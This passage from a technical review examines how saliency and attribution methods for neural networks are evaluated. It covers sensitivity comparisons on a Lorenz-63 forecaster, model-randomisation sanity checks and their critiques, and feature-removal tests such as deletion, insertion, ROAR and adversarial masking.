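|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Vanilla gradients | Derivatives of the true forecast |
| Attribution, reference built in | Gradient times input, three versions of LRP | Derivatives times the current state |
| Attribution, reference chosen | Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values | Derivatives collected along a path from the average state |

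Each family agreed best with its own counterpart. The correlation between the sizes of the scores was 0.86 to 0.99 within a family (leaving out one version of LRP) but only 0.19 to 0.33 across families. Vanilla gradients recovered the instability of the system, with high scores near the crossing, especially for $y$, and low scores in the lobes. Gradient times input gave $x$ and $y$ low scores at the same crossing because both are close to zero there. Both results are valid, since a forecast can be very sensitive to a variable that currently contributes almost nothing to it.

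The exception was a version of LRP that keeps only positive contributions. Its correlation with gradient times input was 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the other two versions. Keeping only the evidence for a class can help in classification, but a temperature forecast depends on the balance between warming and cooling.

This comparison is better evidence about the network than about the methods. Vanilla gradients are by definition the network's derivatives, so any difference from the true derivatives comes from the network's imperfect learning of the system, not from the method. The study also does not show which family is best, because each counterpart follows its own family's definition.

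Its findings on reference inputs apply more widely. Gradient times input compares the current state with zero, which the Lorenz-63 system never visits in its original units. If the engineer first subtracts the average from each variable, a routine step, the same formula compares the current state with the average state, which may also never occur.

Higgs and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) with a network that predicts the global mean temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. When a prediction of 15.4°C was compared with 0°C, the scores highlighted broad areas of the tropics and subtropics. When it was compared with the average for 1850 to 1880, they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. When it was compared with 2025, which was only 0.3°C warmer, all the scores were small.

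Higgs and colleagues drew one map per input by adding the absolute scores over the three outputs, which loses information in two ways. The summed Shapley values show that $y$ is the most important variable, but they don't show that it matters largely through its effect on the forecast of $z$. Taking absolute values also makes the methods look more alike than they are. Correlations between vanilla gradients and the methods with a built-in reference were between −0.08 and 0.02 for signed scores, and up to 0.35 for absolute scores.

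Surprisingly, the network's explanations agreed least with the equations in the stable lobes, where its forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong derivatives and still forecast well. The effect may also be partly arithmetic, since the same small error distorts the pattern of the scores more where the true derivatives are small. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that a saliency map of the network will match the physics.

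### How far results from classification carry over

The formulas apply unchanged to a predicted number, and some of the methods' strengths carry over too. Integrated Gradients did well with the digits and the diamonds, as did Shapley value sampling with the diamonds. The usual settings transfer less well. A reference of zero, a ranking by signed score and a rule that keeps only positive evidence all make sense for a class score, but each can mislead when the output is a quantity. The LSTMs that added and subtracted numbers avoided most of these problems because zero was a natural reference there. The beer-review networks also predict a number, but *Shared Interest* treated their ratings much like classes by sorting them into correct and incorrect.

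Ranking methods for regression requires new evidence, and very little exists. The ABC scores come from one convolutional network for three digits and from a few small data sets, and the inventors of XpertAI produced them. BEExAI covers far more data, but its summary across data sets combines regression with classification, so it cannot show whether the best method differs between the two. Lorenz-63 has only three inputs, compared with millions in a weather model. According to the comparison of software in *BEExAI*, Quantus has the most measures (37) but supports only classification, while the packages that support regression have two to nine.

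A direct test would be to train one architecture on the same data twice, once to predict a number and once to predict a class, and compare the saliency methods on both models. Letzgus and colleagues came close to this in 2021. In addition to their age model, they trained a classifier to predict whether the people in their photographs were over 50, but they compared the two models' maps only by eye, on the same three pictures.

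## Randomising the model to see whether the explanation changes

Comparing saliency maps by eye, as Letzgus and colleagues did with photographs of faces, is risky because a convincing map may have nothing to do with the network. An edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a bird without any network or training data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that an edge detector's output closely resembles some saliency maps. To catch methods that behave like edge detectors, they proposed two tests that destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes.

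### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with a trained network and its saliency map for one image. The researchers replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. This procedure, called cascading randomisation, took 17 stages for Inception v3, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. In a variant, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact, to see which layers a map depends on.

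For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They then trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 percent of these images. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images. They compared its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images. They ran this test on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), with a small convolutional network and a fully connected one. They also ran the weight test on these networks.

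They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, and they computed it with both signed and absolute scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, spread and joint variation of the scores within small windows. For the third measure, the histogram of gradients (HOG), they counted the directions of the edges in each block of 16 by 16 pixels and correlated the counts for the two maps. The gradients here are changes of brightness across the map, not derivatives of the network. Comparing saliency maps with random noise gave values between −0.003 and 0.005 on all of these measures, so a high value does not arise by chance.

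| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |

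Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. Guided backpropagation failed most strikingly on an Inception v4 regression network trained to predict a child's age in months from a hand X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues could not tell the trained network's map from the map of the same network with completely random weights.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on how the maps are compared. In the maps for Inception v3, the bird was still recognisable after many blocks had random weights, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Grad-CAM's result also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it as passing, but its SSIM curve is among the highest, alongside those of the two methods that failed.

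### Why the outline survives

The outline persists in gradient times input because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, and randomising the model doesn't change the input.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Gradient, trained network | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Gradient, random network | 4 | −2 | −3 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
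| Gradient times input, random | 0 | −2 | −15 | 16 |

The two gradients have little in common, and the rank correlation of their absolute values is −0.4. When each gradient is multiplied by the pixel brightness, the absolute scores rank the pixels in the same order, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between the signed scores is only 0.2. Digits on a black background are an extreme case, because every black pixel scores zero whatever the network.

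Vanilla gradients can also show edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its derivative for pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the derivative is the same too. At an edge the pattern differs, and the edge therefore shows up in the map even if $w$ is random. Something similar may happen in deeper networks. It would fit the result on text, where gradients of an untrained LSTM agreed with human annotation better than chance.

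### What follows from passing or failing

If a saliency map stays the same whatever the weights are, it depends only on the input and the architecture. It does not reflect what the network learned, so it is useless for finding faults in a particular network.

A saliency map that changes when the model is randomised may still be wrong, because it can depend on the weights but misrepresent how the network uses them. Random scores drawn anew for each run also change completely, and they explain nothing. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the two tests necessary but not sufficient.

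When a saliency method fails this test in practice, randomising the model's weights usually leaves its map similar but not identical. Researchers also check only a few tasks and a few sets of random weights. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than the strict argument suggests, and most later criticism concerns this difference between the argument and the experiments.

### Photographs and sentences

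Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues applied the weight test to an Inception network for photographs and to a BERT model they had trained to classify sentences from movie reviews (*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, 2021). They used Integrated Gradients in its usual form and without the factor $(x_i - x_i')$, the difference between the input and the reference input.

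On photographs, the maps from the version without this factor looked random from the third randomised layer on. Their SSIM was about half that of the usual version, which kept the outline of the object. Other methods without the factor, including DeepLIFT, were also sensitive to the weights, except those that alter the gradient on its way back, such as guided backpropagation. On sentences, the typical similarity to the original map was about zero for both versions of Integrated Gradients. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to the way people read the maps, because a word's vector has no visible structure and adding up its positive and negative scores cancels much of the influence of the input.

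They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to random weights for text than for images, but this difference may come mostly from using SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. With Spearman's rank correlation, which their appendix gives for both, the difference largely disappears. On images, the correlation drops to about zero once the last layer is randomised, whether or not the map is multiplied by the input. On text, its median is also close to zero, though it varies more. The finding that multiplying by the input preserves the look of a picture still holds.

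The label test gave the same result. On MNIST, the digit was still visible in the usual Integrated Gradients maps after the model was trained on shuffled labels, while the maps without the factor looked random. On text, the highlighted words changed considerably.

One result may depend on how the random weights were drawn. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also computed infidelity, the noise-based measure that Sithakoul and colleagues applied to diamond prices. It rose from 2.8 to 12.7 million for Inception by the third stage of randomisation, but stayed near zero for BERT throughout. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suspect that their scheme for drawing weights made the Inception network much less smooth, and warn that other schemes may give different results. Infidelity also grows with the size of the outputs, so part of the rise may only reflect scale. The scheme seems to matter less for the maps themselves,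 since Adebayo and colleagues obtained the same findings with two distributions of random weights.

### Object detectors

An object detector outputs a class for each object and four coordinates for the box around it, so a saliency method can explain either the class or a coordinate, such as the position of the box's left edge. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each on three detectors. They scored the maps for 15 images by eye, adding points for changes in texture or intensity and deducting them for edge-like outlines and artefacts.

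| Detector | Integrated Gradients, both versions | Guided backpropagation, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5 | 1 |

Guided backpropagation's full score on EfficientDet-D0 has little to do with the quality of its explanations. That detector has no ReLUs, so the method's special rule for them never applies and it computes ordinary gradients. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps. The pattern moved across the image as more weights became random, but SSIM stayed high because the checkerboards resembled each other.

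Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method, but their scores only partly support this. The gap between the two methods on Faster R-CNN is at least as large as any gap between detectors for Integrated Gradients. Their verdicts also conflict. In the discussion, they say every method passes the weight test because all maps changed to some degree, but in the conclusion they say only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. They describe the label test only for a version of SSD trained with random classes and disturbed box coordinates on sonar images of marine debris. No method failed that test, not even guided backpropagation, but for some objects the maps differed only in texture and intensity.

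### When the same map is right for both networks

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) identifies a weakness in the digit tests. An MNIST image contains only one digit. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a network with random weights will also respond mainly to the digit, because the rest of the image is black. The two maps can therefore be similar even when the saliency method is sensitive to the weights. Most ImageNet photographs also show one object near the centre.

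Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, something that affects both the trained network and the images on which researchers test it. They therefore average the difference between the maps over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. The original test is the special case that uses only ordinary tasks.

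They then designed tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. In a third, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The scores were high on both photographs when the network had random weights, but only on the espresso after it was trained on the pairs to about 77 percent accuracy. Guided backpropagation and vanilla gradients passed on all of these tasks.

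This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples with two objects leave little doubt. The method still fails on the original task, though. A doctor who sees the same map for a trained and an untrained bone-age network learns nothing about the training from it, even if the map is right. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested pass when the task is suitable.

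### Noise and the layers that stay the same

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that gave conflicting results for guided backpropagation. It did worse than vanilla gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the weight test, but substantially better than all three when they blurred the most salient patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the drop in the prediction. This held on three convolutional networks.

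One cause is that noise makes two maps look different. Take the same window in two maps, with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$, variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, and covariance $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2 m_1 m_2}{k_1 + m_1^2 + m_2^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_1 + v_2}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. Suppose the weights have no effect on the underlying pattern, which has a variance of 1 in both maps. Without noise, SSIM is 1 and the method fails. If each map also contains its own independent noise with a variance of 3, each total variance is 4, the covariance is still 1, and SSIM falls to about 2/8, or 0.25. The noisy method seems far more sensitive to the weights, although its pattern has not changed at all. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps to explain their good results. In the published version of the paper, Binder and colleagues (2023) add that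 anyone who tunes a saliency method to do well in this test may end up selecting for noise.

The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network working as before. If a pixel doesn't affect the lower layers' output, no weights above them can make it affect the final output, so a faithful map gives that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map, correctly, hardly changed.

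Large activations also tend to stay dominant as they pass through random layers. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if two groups contain the same number of activations and one group is at least ten times as strong, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights. Regions that strongly activate the last learned layer therefore remain prominent in the map.

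They accept the principle of the test but would use it only to check whether randomising the weights changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. The argument about noise supports this well. The argument about lower layers applies only while some of those layers keep their learned weights, so it cannot explain why guided backpropagation gave the same map for the bone-age network after every weight was randomised.

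### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test. One revision, Smooth MPRT (after "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces noise by averaging each network's maps over 50 slightly disturbed copies of the input before comparing the original network's maps with the randomised network's. Gradient-based methods then did noticeably worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise does not explain most of the gap.

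The other revision, Efficient MPRT, drops the comparison of maps. It randomises the whole network at once, which avoids the problem with the order of layers, and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ the map of the random network, and $p_i$ the share of pixels with scores in the $i$-th of $B$ bins. If the entropy $\xi$ rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. The idea is that a random network has less definite outputs, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly.

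This version ranked guided backpropagation above vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random saliency ranked lower than in the original test, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes came out slightly below it.

Efficient MPRT has its own weakness, because a histogram does not show where the scores are. If the scores were shuffled among the pixels, the histogram would stay the same and $q$ would be 0, just as if the map had not changed. The test therefore cannot reliably show whether the explanation changed.

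Hedström and colleagues also checked the reliability of the tests, for instance by adding small disturbances that should not change the ranking of methods. Each revision beat the original in 12 of 16 combinations of data, network and saliency methods, usually by a small margin. The best score was 0.74, where a perfect test would score 1.

The explanations from all ten saliency methods in the study changed to some degree when the model's weights were randomised, so all ten pass the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend. The test rejects guided backpropagation only if one requires a substantial change, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and decides how much change is substantial for a given task.

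### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who propose a saliency method still often report the weight test, but they run it in different ways. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomises only the attention modules of a vision transformer and judges the maps by eye. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports both rank correlation and ordinary correlation, and the ordinary correlation is higher. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a VGG16 and measures SSIM, but treats the result only as a complementary check because of the test's known shortcomings.

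*Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all layers and leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. It uses rank correlation and HOG instead. This solves less than it seems to, because independent noise lowers rank correlation too.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows why a single measure is not enough. After complete randomisation, the map built into this vision transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which on its own would suggest a clear failure, but the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is nearly always high for smooth maps without negative scores. If all scores in two maps lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their cosine similarity is at least 0.98, however differently the maps rank the patches.

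### Methods that see only the outputs

Randomising the weights affects a model-agnostic method only through the network's outputs. If the outputs stay the same for every altered input, the map must too, and this is not a fault in the method. An occlusion score normally changes when the outputs do, so passing the test is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of quality.

There are few published results. Adebayo and colleagues plotted the weight test results for one perturbation method in their appendix but did not discuss them. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), maps from a model that learns which pixels to mask became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomised. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) includes a model-agnostic method, Feature Permutation,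 in its weight test on a ResNet-50, and adds a check that shuffles the input pixels.

Some features of a model-agnostic map are independent of the model's outputs. LIME's superpixels follow the edges in the image, so their borders stay the same when the weights change. RISE covers random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighted by the network's output. If a random network gives nearly the same output for every mask, the map is almost even, whatever the image shows. In *qZACH-ViT*, RISE had a cosine similarity close to 1 after randomisation, although its ranking of the patches had deteriorated.

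LIME and Shapley value sampling draw new altered inputs for each run, so two maps of the same trained network differ even though the weights are the same. Before attributing a change in the map to randomised weights, one should run the method twice on the trained network and measure how much the maps differ. SIS may produce no explanation for a random network to compare, because the network's output may never reach the threshold.

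## Removing features to test an explanation

Randomising the weights can show that a saliency map depends on what the network learned, but not that the highlighted features matter to the prediction. Removal tests check this more directly, by removing the top-scoring features without changing the network. But the network needs a complete input, so removed pixels, for example, have to be replaced with other values, and those values affect the result.

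### Four scores from two curves

Let $S_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest saliency. Write $x^{\setminus S}$ for the input with the features in $S$ replaced, and $x^{S}$ for the input that keeps only those features and replaces all the others. With $d$ features and $f$ for the output of the predicted class, the two scores most common for images are

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{\setminus S_k}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{S_k}\big)$$

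A good map has a low deletion score, because the model's output falls quickly as the top features are removed, and a high insertion score, because the output rises quickly as the same features are added to an empty image.

For text, researchers often test a single selection of words $R$:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f\big(x^{\setminus R}\big), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f\big(x^{R}\big)$$

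High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score means the selected words alone produce nearly the full output.

Suppose a network gives the review "dull, predictable plot" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and a saliency method ranks the words in the order they appear.

| Number of top words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with these words masked | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
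| Output with only these words kept | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The deletion score is the average of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, which is 0.30. The insertion score is the average of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, about 0.82. For the top two words, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Comprehensiveness therefore uses one point from the deletion curve, and sufficiency uses one from the insertion curve. Atanasova and colleagues also follow a deletion curve by masking words progressively, but they measure the F1 score on a whole data set instead of a single output.

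### What fills the gap

An altered input may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. But when they trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs remained, so most of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

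The replacement value can also carry information. A black patch removes nothing from a black object. Take a toy network that recognises a dark ball on a light background, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

$$f(x) = 3\,(1 - x_{\text{ball}}) + x_{\text{background}}$$

The output is 4 for a black ball on a white background. The table compares the deletion scores of a map that ranks the ball first and a map that ranks the background first.

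| Replacement value | Ball first | Background first | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.50 | 3.00 | Background first |
| Grey | 2.25 | 2.75 | Ball first |
| White | 1.00 | 2.50 | Ball first |

The ball's brightness affects this network three times as much as the background's does. Yet when the removed features are replaced with black, the map that ranks the background first scores better on the test.

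### Eleven replacement values

The same thing happens in real networks. Picard, Boissin and colleagues, in *Back to the Baseline*, tested a ResNet50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs. For the ResNet50, they computed deletion scores for more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 images and repeated the test with different replacement values. They used eleven values in all, and nine of them for the transformer:

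- a single colour: zero, the average or median colour of the data set, or a random colour
- uniform or normally distributed noise
- material from the image itself: its average colour, or its pixels shuffled either locally or across the whole picture
- the image with the strengths or the positions (phases) of its spatial frequencies scrambled

For both networks, the methods' deletion ranking depended heavily on the value used to replace the removed features. A developer could therefore make a method look good by choosing a value that favors it. Picard and colleagues present the rankings as charts but don't report a rank correlation, which would show how much the rankings change.

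Insertion gave a much steadier ranking than deletion on the ResNet50, but only a slightly steadier one on the transformer. The researchers also measured how unfamiliar each altered image was, using the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar images. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, so it gives the highest score to the map that makes the picture recognisable soonest. Its ranking may be stable because it mostly reflects how the network handles unfamiliar images, which would make that stability a weak reason to prefer insertion.

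Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make rankings less dependent on the replacement value. Picard and colleagues tested this with 12 methods and ten replacement values, and found that the ranking still changed with the value used.

None of the usual replacement values removed information thoroughly while keeping the images familiar. The more a value lowered the network's class scores, the stranger the images became. For several values, the ResNet50 also confidently assigned a class to an image made only of the replacement.

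Using software to replace removed features with a realistic background can produce very misleading scores. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful map ranks the snow first. The software removes the snow, then fills the gap with more snow based on the rest of the picture. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

The remedy in *Back to the Baseline* is to compute a neutral image for each network. The image keeps the average frequency strengths $r$ of the training photographs, and an optimiser adjusts the phases $\varphi$ to minimise

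$$\big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts frequencies back into pixels and $f_\ell$ gives the values that enter the last layer. If these values reach zero, only the constants in the last layer determine the class scores. The resulting images removed more information than the usual values while staying closer to the training data.

This is an improvement on both measures, but it doesn't show that the new ranking of saliency methods is correct. A patch from an image that is neutral as a whole may not be neutral when pasted into a photograph, because its borders create new edges. The optimiser may also miss the best solution, as the researchers acknowledge. Comparing architectures is harder still because each network has its own neutral image. If a method scores better on a transformer than on a ResNet50, the cause could be the different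 replacement images.

### When the method and the test use the same value

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley value sampling all need a replacement value of their own. If the test uses the same one, they may have an unfair advantage. A linear model shows why. For $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, replacing feature $i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

whatever else is missing. The best possible deletion order sorts the features by this quantity, which is also exactly what occlusion computes when it uses $r$. In the ball example, occlusion with black scores the ball 0 and the background 1, which gives the winning order for the black test. With white, the scores are 3 and 0, the winning order for the white test.

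Integrated Gradients gives the same scores when $r$ is the reference input, so the advantage isn't limited to model-agnostic methods. Picard and colleagues prove that when removed features are replaced with zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the lowest possible deletion score for any linear model.

They also claim that vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad become optimal when the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the removed features. The sign seems wrong, because this noise averages 0.5 and so raises the output by half of each feature's weight on average. With weights of 3 and 1, disturbing the larger one first raises the output by 1.5 and then by 2 in total, while the other order gives 0.5 and then 2. Low deletion scores are better, so ranking the largest weight first gives the worst result. The broader conclusion still holds, because with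 this noise the best order depends only on the weights, not on the pixel values.

In a deep network, the advantage is certain only for the first step of the curve. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one patch, and the network may respond differently when several are missing. In the earlier example of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, occlusion gave both inputs a score of zero, although removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Picard and colleagues kept each saliency method's default settings and varied only the replacement in the test, so the size of the advantage in real networks remains unclear. Measuring it would require running a method such as occlusion with several replacement values, then testing every map with each of those values.

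### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which makes the altered images familiar to the network. They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the saliency method had found pixels that a network needs to classify the images well.

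This test was run on three photograph datasets with ResNet-50. The table gives the accuracy of the new networks after 90 percent of the pixels were removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better saliency method.

| Pixels removed by | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random choice | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
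| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation generally did worse than choosing features at random. The paper reports that this was true at every level of removal, but guided backpropagation did slightly better than random at 10 percent on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better than a single gradient and often worse.

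The failure is partly due to Hooker and colleagues ranking pixels by signed values, so a pixel with a large negative gradient counted as the least important. When they squared the scores first, all three methods did slightly better than random choice. The poor result for the signed gradient therefore doesn't apply to vanilla gradients, which use absolute values.

ROAR also tests a retrained network instead of the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) says ROAR instead measures how well a method finds the key features of the data set.

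An artificial example in the ROAR paper shows that the features a model relies on can differ from those a retrained model needs. The data has 16 features, which all contain the same random noise, but only four contain any information about the label. The paper tests the worst possible ranking for a linear model, with the 12 uninformative features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed. With retraining, as ROAR requires, it stayed the same until the informative features began to go. The paper concludes that only ROAR exposed the bad ranking. But a least-squares model gives the 12 features nonzero weights, because it can use them to subtract the noise from the other four. The drop without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on them, while ROAR measured how well a new model could do without them.

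Redundancy has a similar effect. If either of two groups of pixels is enough to identify a bird, a new network trained without one group can learn to use the other, even if the original network never used it.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the correct label. Removing exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network can learn to identify the bird from that shape. This may partly explain why the edge detector did worse than random choice.

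Smooth maps also seem to score better under ROAR. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports no loss of accuracy for Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, which both produce smooth maps, did best. The paper's own method matched these two once its maps were blurred.

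*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring a saliency map often improves its ROAR score, even though blurring uses neither the network nor the data and so cannot add information about how the network decides. The link between blur and good scores appeared on three image collections, and also in ROAD, a variant that fills in the removed pixels by noisy interpolation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so a bias toward blurry maps may partly explain their large lead.

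ROAR requires too much computation for many researchers. The original study trained five networks on each of 540 altered data sets, including those for a variant that keeps the top pixels, for a total of 2,700 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three runs each, or 120 networks, and uses CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long.

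### Adversarial values as the replacement

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, keep the original network and change the replacement instead. AIM stands for Adversarial Information Masking. An adversarial input is a slightly altered copy that makes the network give a wrong answer. The procedure builds one by repeatedly moving each feature a small step in the direction that increases the classification error. It then copies the altered values into the selected features only:

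$$x' = (1 - M)\odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

where $M$ is 1 for the selected features and 0 elsewhere. Hsieh and colleagues choose the maximum size of the changes so that accuracy falls to about chance when every feature has its adversarial value. They replace features once with the most salient first and once with the least salient first, and a faithful map should produce a large gap between the two accuracy curves.

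Tests on nine data sets of images, sounds and brain recordings (EEG) compared three ways of replacing removed features: AIM, zeros and interpolation from neighbouring features. A different set of saliency methods performed best with each kind of replacement.

| Data | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound, waveform | Gradient, absolute | Integrated Gradients, absolute | Integrated Gradients, absolute |
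| Sound, spectrogram | SmoothGrad, absolute | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, electrodes | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, time | SmoothGrad-Squared | Gradient times input, absolute | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

To decide which replacement to trust, they checked whether random saliency produced no gap between the curves, as it should. AIM generally came closest. They also checked whether the two removal orders ranked the saliency methods alike. AIM had the highest rank correlation in 30 of 48 combinations of data, network and type of feature, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. On images, it had the highest in only 5 of 9 combinations. Hsieh and colleagues warn that a consistent ranking can still be biased.

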